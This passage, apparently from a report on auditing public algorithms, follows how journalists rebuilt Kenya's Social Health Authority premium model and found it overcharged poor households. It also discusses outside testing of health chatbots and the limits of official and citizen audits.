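Staff should test the chatbot separately. If they check 300 randomly chosen complaints and find that it sent them all to the right office, its true error rate is probably below 1 percent. If everyone used the chatbot, that could still mean up to 78 misdirected complaints a day at the current volume of about 7,800. Staff should also listen to the recordings, because the chatbot can mishear a complaint and send it to the wrong office with a convincing summary.

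Making it easier to complain also creates more work for the officials who decide cases. If complaints double and the number of officials doesn't, each official has half as much time per case and is more tempted to close cases quickly. India's national auditor found a similar lack of follow-up in pensions, where monitors reported irregular payments in several states but no one acted on their reports for 2017–18 to 2019–20, according to CAG's *Report No. 10 of 2023* (2023). For complaints about a lost benefit, the software could prevent officials from marking a case as resolved until they enter a payment reference or the result of a field check.

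## Auditing a system from outside the agency

Phone surveys, field checks and appeals work only if the agency wants to know about its mistakes. If it doesn't, someone outside has to test the system with whatever data they can get. In 2025 and 2026, journalists used public data to rebuild the model that sets health-insurance premiums in Kenya and found that it overestimated the means of most of the poorest families.

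### How Kenya sets a premium

Employers deduct 2.75 percent of a salaried worker's pay for Kenya's Social Health Authority (SHA), with a minimum of 300 shillings (about $2.30) a month, allAfrica reports. But about 83 percent of Kenyan workers are in the informal economy and have no payslip. For them, SHA predicts the household's income and charges 2.75 percent of the prediction, with the same minimum.

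The family answers dozens of questions about things such as its toilet, roof and radio, often with help from a community health volunteer. A linear regression then estimates consumption per person from 43 variables, with separate weights for towns and the countryside, according to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. This is a proxy means test like Togo's, except that it determines what people owe rather than what they receive.

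The minimum premium of 300 shillings a month applies to any household with a monthly income below about 10,900 shillings (300 ÷ 0.0275). A premium of 650 shillings implies an income of about 23,600. Peris Nduta, who washes other people's clothes in Nairobi, was charged that premium when she broke her leg and needed an operation. The hospital told her to pay for a full year, 7,800 shillings ($60), and her friends raised less than half of it, The Elephant reports. She had the operation a week later but hasn't been able to afford further premiums or aftercare.

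Nduta couldn't have worked out her bill in advance. The government published the formula in its official gazette in March 2024, but only in statistical notation that referred to "household-specific and individual-specific indicators" without naming the variables or giving their weights. Brian Lishenga, who heads an association of private hospitals, said the formula was incomprehensible.

### Why the designers accepted overcharging the poor

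David Khaoya, a health economist, worked on the formula's early design for Palladium, a US-funded consultancy that advised the health ministry. He told the reporters that the designers knew the formula would make mistakes and had to choose which kind to reduce. They could try to assess poor households correctly and undercharge some rich ones, or assess rich households correctly and overcharge more of the poor. The government chose to assess the rich correctly.

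Khaoya reasoned that a rich person who gets a low bill will never report it, while a poor person who gets a high bill can appeal. The first claim is true, but the second depends on whether appeals work. Florence Atieno, who struggled to pay her premium while pregnant, used SHA's automated appeal line and was refused without a reason, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026). There seem to be no published figures on how many people appeal or how many succeed.

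The treasury also had a reason to prefer high estimates. One engineer said that when the first revenue projections came in, the government asked whether the model could produce "a higher yield". Charging families 650 shillings instead of 300 raises more money unless over 54 percent of those who would have paid 300 stop paying (1 − 300/650). A scheme could therefore collect more even if half of these families lost their cover.

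### Warnings before the launch

SHA had hired IDinsight, an international consultancy, to evaluate the model. IDinsight delivered its final report at the end of September 2024, days before the launch on October 1. In it, the firm called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The model was based on a household survey that was out of date and had too few people from very poor areas.

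A new national survey was impossible in the time left. *Hiding Behind AI* (Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues, 2026) reproduces passages in which the consultants recommended "focusing on risk management in the short term" instead of improving accuracy. They expected their proposed adjustments to improve predictions for low-income households by 7 percent, but did not guarantee that the model would be better overall. They also wanted a way for people to contest their premiums.

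An unnamed source said the World Bank and the International Labour Organization had also warned that the model would handle irregular earnings poorly. Another source described resistance inside the health ministry and pressure from "a very high place" to go ahead. These accounts are hard to verify, but IDinsight's report is written evidence, and its date shows that the evaluation came too late to delay anything.

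### The audit, step by step

Lighthouse Reports, the Kenyan newsroom Africa Uncensored and The Guardian spent more than ten months on the investigation. Another team could follow the same steps.

1. **Ask for the missing parts.** In August 2025, Africa Uncensored used Kenya's access-to-information law to request the exact formula, variables and weights.
2. **Complain when the agency refuses.** SHA didn't acknowledge the request. The reporters complained to the Ombudsman, who ordered SHA to respond.
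3. **Use a partial answer.** In November 2025, SHA sent a ten-page document with the formula, the 43 variables and the name of the survey. It withheld the weights.
4. **Get the survey data.** The national statistics bureau had published most of the survey, which covers about 17,000 households. The reporters asked the bureau directly for the missing data on possessions.
5. **Rebuild the model.** They matched each variable to a survey question, then split the rural and urban households into two groups each. They calculated the weights from 80 percent of the households.
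6. **Test it on the rest.** They predicted the consumption of the other 20 percent and compared the results with what those households had told the surveyors.
7. **Let others check the work.** Academics at three universities reviewed the rebuilt model, and the reporters published their code. They also sent SHA their findings before publication but got no reply.

The fifth step works because ordinary least squares gives only one best set of weights for a given dataset. If SHA used the survey and formula it named, the reporters' weights should be close to the real ones. The reporters didn't need access to SHA's software, which a private consortium owns.

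### What the rebuilt model got wrong

| Test on held-back households | Result |
|---|---|
| Variation explained (R²), urban | 0.66 |
| Variation explained (R²), rural | 0.46 |
| Poorest households: consumption overestimated | 80% |
| Poorest households: consumption predicted correctly | 16% |
| Richest households: consumption underestimated | More than 60% |
| Exclusion error, poorest 40 percent | 39% |
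| Exclusion error, poorest 25 percent | More than 50% |

The 80 percent is so much higher than the 39 percent because the model can overestimate a household's means and still put it in the right group. If a family in the poorest tenth looks like one in the poorest third, for example, the model still places it in the poorest 40 percent.

The model does better than random selection, which would miss 60 percent of the poorest 40 percent and 75 percent of the poorest quarter. But its low R² values lead to overestimates. For a family one log unit below the average, the typical overestimate is about 40 percent in towns (e^0.34 ≈ 1.40) and 72 percent in the countryside (e^0.54 ≈ 1.72).

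The model was more likely to place a poor family above the poverty line if it had electricity, consisted mostly of women, lived in a richer county or had a head who had finished secondary school. One young woman in the survey was a farmhand in Meru county who usually walked four kilometres to work and ate less than she wanted. The model put her income at nearly twice the true figure, partly because she had wooden walls, electricity and a secondary-school education. Most people with those things are better off than she was, and none of the model's variables could distinguish her from them.

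The reporters also tested IDinsight's adjustments, which replaced the single regression with two steps. The first sorted households into low, middle and high incomes, and the second sorted them into narrower bands. A few fixed rules overrode the result. For example, any household whose head was retired or not working went into the band for 5,000 to 10,000 shillings. The original model placed 54 percent of households in the correct band, and the adjusted one placed 47 percent.

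That result appears to contradict the 7 percent improvement IDinsight expected, but the consultants used their own survey, while the reporters tested the changes on the older national survey. Neither result shows how well the adjusted model would work on today's families. It's also unclear whether SHA ever used the adjusted model, because the authority told the reporters in November 2025 that it was still using the original.

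### How far to trust the audit

Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that its rebuilt model may differ from the real one, because SHA could have cleaned the data or adjusted the predictions without disclosing it. However, the rebuilt model's R² values are similar to those in a working paper on the same survey by at least one researcher involved in SHA's early design.

Sampling error is a smaller problem. The test group had about 3,400 households, so the poorest 40 percent would include around 1,360. That gives the 39 percent figure a margin of error of less than three points, or somewhat more if neighbouring households resemble each other.

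An outside group could check how closely the rebuilt model matches the original by asking 300 recently registered families for their answers and bills. If the rebuilt model produced the same bill as the original for all 300, the two would probably disagree in fewer than 1 percent of cases.

Families may also leave off SHA's form some possessions that they would mention in a survey, which would lower the estimate. SHA said it tries to take some answers from government databases instead, but those records may be wrong too.

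Lighthouse Reports didn't compare the model with other ways of setting premiums, so its results can't show which method Kenya should use. An earlier Kenyan scheme relied largely on health volunteers and village elders to pick poor families for free insurance. It enrolled 882,291 households, but only 48 percent completed biometric registration, and many didn't know they were enrolled, according to KEMRI-Wellcome Trust's *Who Is Poor?*. Local politicians influenced some of the lists. The Standard's *Study exposes gaps in SHA* reports that the Institute of Economic Affairs, a Kenyan think tank, has suggested combining the means test with other ways of verifying what people can pay. That combination would also need testing.

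### SHA's defence

SHA responded publicly in May 2026, two days after the investigation appeared. It said that 92 percent of assessed informal households owed 850 shillings a month or less, with 45 percent owing 300 to 500 shillings and 47 percent owing 501 to 850 (Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*).

These figures don't show whether the bills are right. A family that should pay 300 shillings but owes 650 would also be among the 92 percent. Informal workers who joined the old national insurance fund paid a flat 500 shillings, and SHA's figures imply that more than half of assessed households now owe more.

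SHA argued that the old fund was unfair because a person earning 10,000 shillings a month paid 5 percent of it, while someone earning a million paid 0.17 percent, Nairobi Leo reports. This is a good argument for charging a percentage of income, but the person on 10,000 shillings benefits only if the estimate of their income is roughly right. Their correct premium would be the 300-shilling minimum, which is 3 percent of their income. If the model estimates the household's income at 23,600 shillings, the premium is 650 shillings, or 6.5 percent of their actual income.

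The authority also said it groups similar households into bands and charges the lowest rate in each, which would offset some overestimates. The bands it uses for billing must be narrower than the ones it published, because everyone in the published 501-to-850 band would owe 501 shillings, and Nduta was charged 650. SHA added that some of the criticised features were still under development and didn't affect current premiums. It promised faster appeals with clearer explanations.

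One of the critics' figures also needs care because it depends on household size. The Elephant reports that 650 shillings can be 10 percent or more of income for people below the poverty line. That is about right for someone living alone at the urban line of 7,193 shillings a month. But the line is per person, so a family of four at the line would have about 28,800 shillings a month, of which 650 is 2.3 percent. Neither side can show how many families SHA overcharges without knowing the families' size and income.

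SHA could estimate how many households it overcharges, and by how much, by measuring the consumption of 400 randomly chosen households and comparing each one's bill with 2.75 percent of its consumption. If each interview took three hours, as in Togo, this would take 150 staff days plus travel.

### What has changed since

The premium model was still in use in November 2026. By then 33.7 million people were registered with SHA, according to President William Ruto. SHA's last detailed figures, for March 2026, list 16.8 million principal members, 12.6 million of them in the informal sector, but only 4.78 million active contributors. If all 4.2 million salaried members were paying, fewer than 5 percent of informal-sector members were. High premiums may be one reason. Some members may also have little cash, or see no point in paying until they are ill.

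The strongest order to change the model came before the investigation was published. In March 2026 the High Court ruled that the government had violated the right to health by launching the scheme before it was ready. Justice Bahati Mwamuye gave the government 90 days to file a plan that included fair means testing for informal workers (Gitonga, *SHIF rollout unconstitutional, court rules*, 2026). He also ordered an accessible complaints mechanism and quarterly progress reports for a year (Capital FM, *Court rebukes govt over hurried SHIF rollout, demands quarterly progress reports*, 2026).

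The deadline passed in June, and there seems to be no public report that the government filed the plan. The reported order doesn't define "fair". A court could make such an order easier to enforce by requiring an independent test and setting a maximum exclusion error.

*SHA under legal fire as petition questions healthcare financing framework in Kenya* (Capital FM, 2026) describes another petition, filed three days after the investigation came out, that challenges SHA's legal authority to collect premiums and process claims. In June a judge moved it to Nairobi, where similar cases were pending, according to *Petition on SHA legality transferred to Milimani court Human Rights Division* (Walter, 2026). Even if the petition succeeds, a new law could authorise the same inaccurate model. The November ruling on the digital platform's 2 percent fee doesn't affect how SHA calculates premiums.

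Kenya's government has been more willing to give up its means test for university funding than the one for SHA. In July 2026 Ruto announced plans to abandon the university test, and Senator Boni Khalwale urged him to apply the same reasoning to SHA, allAfrica reports. Rights groups and students had challenged the university model in court, according to a judgment published by Kenya Law (2024). The difference may be partly because students are easier to organise than millions of informal workers who each receive a separate bill.

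### What this kind of audit needs

An information law is of little use unless someone can enforce it. Kenya's Ombudsman got an answer about the premium model within about three months of the original request. allAfrica reports that in July 2026 the same office ordered the release of payment records for hospitals within 21 days and warned that it would otherwise recommend prosecuting SHA's chief executive. The requester had asked for those records in November 2025, nearly eight months earlier. A reporter should therefore send the first request well before they need the results.

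Where there is no such law, a member of parliament can ask for the variables, or a funder can make publishing them a condition of its grant. They sometimes also appear in tender documents and in academic papers by the model's designers.

The survey data must also be open. When Africa Check, a fact-checking organisation, examined Ruto's claim about SHA's growth, a government spokesperson said the registration figure came from a live dashboard "with limited access". But published statistics showed that the old fund had about 30 million members and dependants in 2022, not the 8 million Ruto cited.

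Kenya's model was also unusually easy to rebuild. Togo's phone model used about a thousand measures from private phone records, which no reporter could lawfully obtain. An outside team can still audit such a system by surveying people in the affected area to measure how poor they are and ask whether they received the benefit. This takes more fieldwork, but it tests the actual programme, including registration and payment, rather than a copy of the model.

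Finally, the work needs people who can both do statistics and work with sources. An AI coding assistant could now write the regression in minutes, but someone would still have to press the Ombudsman, persuade insiders to talk and find families willing to describe their bills. Few newsrooms can pay for ten months of this work. A university department could do the statistics and leave the interviews to local reporters.

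### Testing a language model from outside

If every variable has one weight, each of the two versions of Kenya's formula has only 44 unknown numbers, and the survey is enough to calculate them. A large language model has billions, and outsiders don't have its training data. They can only send it questions and judge the answers, as Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda did when they tested whether models could reach official pages in 166 countries.

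Suppose a patients' group wants to test a ministry's health chatbot. With a nurse, it writes 200 questions and lists the facts that a safe answer to each must contain. It then asks every question in English and in Swahili. The pairs in which both answers pass or both fail reveal nothing about the difference between languages. If b pairs fail only in Swahili and c fail only in English, the difference is probably not due to chance when

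|b − c| / √(b + c) > 1.96

If 30 cases fail only in Swahili and 10 fail only in English, the result is (30 − 10) ÷ √(30 + 10), or about 3.2. The group could use the same method to test whether the patient's sex or district affects the advice, changing only that detail each time.

A language model may also answer the same question differently each time. If it gives a dangerous answer one time in ten, a tester who asks once will probably miss it. Asking 29 times gives a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9²⁹). The group could do this for its 20 riskiest questions, which would produce 580 answers. A nurse who spent five minutes checking each of these and each of the 400 answers in the language test would need about 82 hours.

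The group should date every answer, since the model may change, and keep half the questions secret from the vendor. If it asks the secret questions again every few months, it can see whether the service has really improved.

Typed questions in clean Swahili will make most chatbots look better than they are, so the group should include misspelled questions and real recordings, with the speakers' permission. If a service accepts only registered users, the group can ask patients or farmers to share their own conversations, although people who volunteer may have had unusually bad experiences.

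Outsiders also can't tell how often a fault affects people. A wrong answer about a rare snakebite may be less urgent than a slightly wrong answer about fever that thousands of parents receive. An information request should therefore cover the number of questions the service gets on each topic, as well as the model's version, its instructions, the documents it searches and any earlier test results. The agency still needs the system's logs to find out which stage caused a wrong answer.

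### What official auditors can do

A supreme audit institution can demand records that reporters can only request. Kenya's constitution lets the Auditor-General summon witnesses, so the office could seek the real weights, the bills and the record of appeals, and would not need to rebuild the model.

Auditor-General Nancy Gathungu has already found that 26.8 billion shillings of the health fund's payments for the year to June 2025, or 29 percent of the total, lacked supporting records, according to Nation's *Auditor-General exposes Sh50bn SHA rip-off*. In one case, the fund paid for four open-heart surgeries on the same patient in a day. The health minister said the problems dated from the transition to the new system and that the 26.8 billion represented expected future claims.

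Finding four heart operations in a day requires no knowledge of AI. Auditors could run equally simple searches on premiums, looking for families with identical answers but different bills, or for counties where premiums are high compared with measured incomes. No official audit of the premium model's accuracy seems to exist so far.

The Office of the Auditor-General has little time for such an audit. By law, it must report within six months of the end of the financial year, but agencies have the first three of those months to submit their accounts. For 2024/25, the treasury made the agencies' deadline a month earlier, which left auditors four months, according to the office's *Auditor-General's Summary Report on National Government 2024/2025* (2026).

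Besides ministries, counties and state companies, the office's mandate includes 9,397 secondary schools, 354 hospitals and about 1,490 colleges and training centres. If all of these submitted accounts, the office would have to finish more than 130 audits every working day for four months. Gathungu also reports that agencies often ignore her recommendations without penalty, and that her office depends for its budget on parliament and on the treasury, which it also has to audit.

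Kenya's auditors are nevertheless among the stronger ones in the region. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Kenya's Audit Office wins award for best performance audit* (2026) reports that in May 2026 they won a prize for the best performance audit among English-speaking African audit offices. A performance audit examines whether a programme works, so it suits an AI system better than a check of the annual accounts. The office can also do it outside the four busiest months. Audit offices in poorer countries may not have anyone who can test a model, though nobody seems to have published a count of how many lack such staff.

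### Guidance, training and recent audits

Much of auditors' international work on AI concerns how they can use it themselves. Du's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing* reports that this was the theme of one of the main sessions at their 2025 world congress, organised by INTOSAI. Using AI to read invoices may help an audit office work faster, but it doesn't check the ministry's AI. INTOSAI also has a working group on IT audits. Daily Excelsior's *INTOSAI adopts cybersecurity, remote audits work plan for 2026-28* reports that the group's plan for those years gives priority to cybersecurity and remote audits.

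The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK explain in *Auditing machine learning algorithms* what to examine at each stage, from the training data to the finished model. In 2022, the Dutch office used a similar approach to examine nine government algorithms and found that only three met all its basic requirements.

The largest recent exercise was less detailed. Twelve audit offices, from Albania to Switzerland, assessed how well their governments were prepared for AI and published a joint report in March 2026, according to SAI Israel (2026). None of the offices was in a low-income country. Such a review can reveal that a ministry has no list of its AI systems or no official responsible for them, but not how many families a particular model overcharges.

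The INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI), which supports audit offices in developing countries, ran a programme from 2022 to 2025 on auditing government technology and on auditors' own use of technology. It followed this with a competition in which audit offices and partners develop AI tools, according to IDI's *AI and Tech in Audit Challenge 2026 Announcement* (2026). IDI also plans to offer training in AI and a shared collection of audit guides, tools and questions, according to its *Relevant SAIs Operational Plan 2026* (2025). For a small office, tested code for checking a proxy means test would probably be more useful than another set of principles.

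Countries could also share auditors. Suppose the first audit of an eligibility model takes 110 staff days, and repeating it in another country takes 60 because the team already has the code and the questions. A shared team would need 350 staff days to cover five countries (110 + 4 × 60), compared with 550 if each country worked alone. Two people working full time could do that in less than a year.

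Foreign auditors may have no legal right to see citizens' records, so the national audit office would have to hold the data and sign the report. The shared regional team could bring the software and run it there. This also offers some protection, because a government can't cut the regional team's budget as easily as its own auditor's. But the government could still refuse to let the team in, and only the national parliament can question the minister afterwards.

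Even with a shared team, most systems will go unaudited in any year. The office should select some systems for audit because they affect many poor people and select the others at random, so that no agency can be sure it will avoid an audit. It should announce this policy before the agencies launch their systems.

### Do outside checks change what officials do?

The best evidence that announcing an audit works comes from village road projects in Indonesia. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages that were about to build roads with public money. A village normally had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. Olken arranged for randomly chosen villages to learn before construction that an audit was certain.

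To measure theft, engineers dug into the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used. Surveyors checked local prices and wages. The researchers compared the estimated cost with what each village had reported spending. The gap was about 28 percent in villages with the usual chance of an audit and about 19 percent where an audit was certain.

Project leaders in the audited villages also adapted by giving more jobs to their relatives, which auditors were less likely to penalise. An agency that expects an AI audit could do something similar. For example, if auditors look only at the exclusion error among people the model has scored, the agency can lower the figure by leaving difficult cases unscored. Auditors should choose the measure themselves and count everyone entitled to the benefit.

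The comparison with AI is limited because a village head who is stealing cement knows how to stop, but a benefits director may not know how to make a model more accurate. An audit is more likely to affect decisions the director controls, such as whether to launch despite a consultant's warning or how many people to assign to appeals. The official also has to face some risk from the audit. Gathungu's experience suggests that audits become easier to ignore when nobody imposes a penalty.

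Olken also tried inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. On average, this did little to reduce the amount missing. Villagers could notice if they hadn't received their wages, but couldn't easily tell whether a road contained too little gravel. People who receive an AI system's decisions have the same difficulty. Nduta could see that her premium was unaffordable, but it took a statistical test to show that the model overestimated poor families in general.

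Monitoring by citizens had more encouraging early results in Uganda. *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) studied 50 rural clinics. In half the areas, local organisations showed residents how their clinic was performing and brought them together with its staff to agree on improvements. After a year, outpatient visits were 20 percent higher than in the other areas and deaths among children under five were 33 percent lower.

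*The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2019) reports a later trial of a similar programme in 376 health centres, which did not find such effects. Treatment quality and patients' satisfaction improved slightly, but people did not use the clinics more and child deaths did not fall. Child mortality in Uganda had dropped a lot between the two trials, so there was less room for improvement. The first result may also have been partly luck, because a trial with 25 clinics in each group can detect only very large effects and tends to overestimate those it detects.

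The larger trial is the better guide, so a ministry shouldn't expect to control an AI system by publishing its error rate and leaving citizens to complain. Kenya's Social Health Authority ignored the reporters' request until the Ombudsman ordered it to answer. A group that finds a fault in a public AI system will probably achieve more by taking the evidence to an ombudsman, court or funder that can set a deadline and penalise the agency for missing it.
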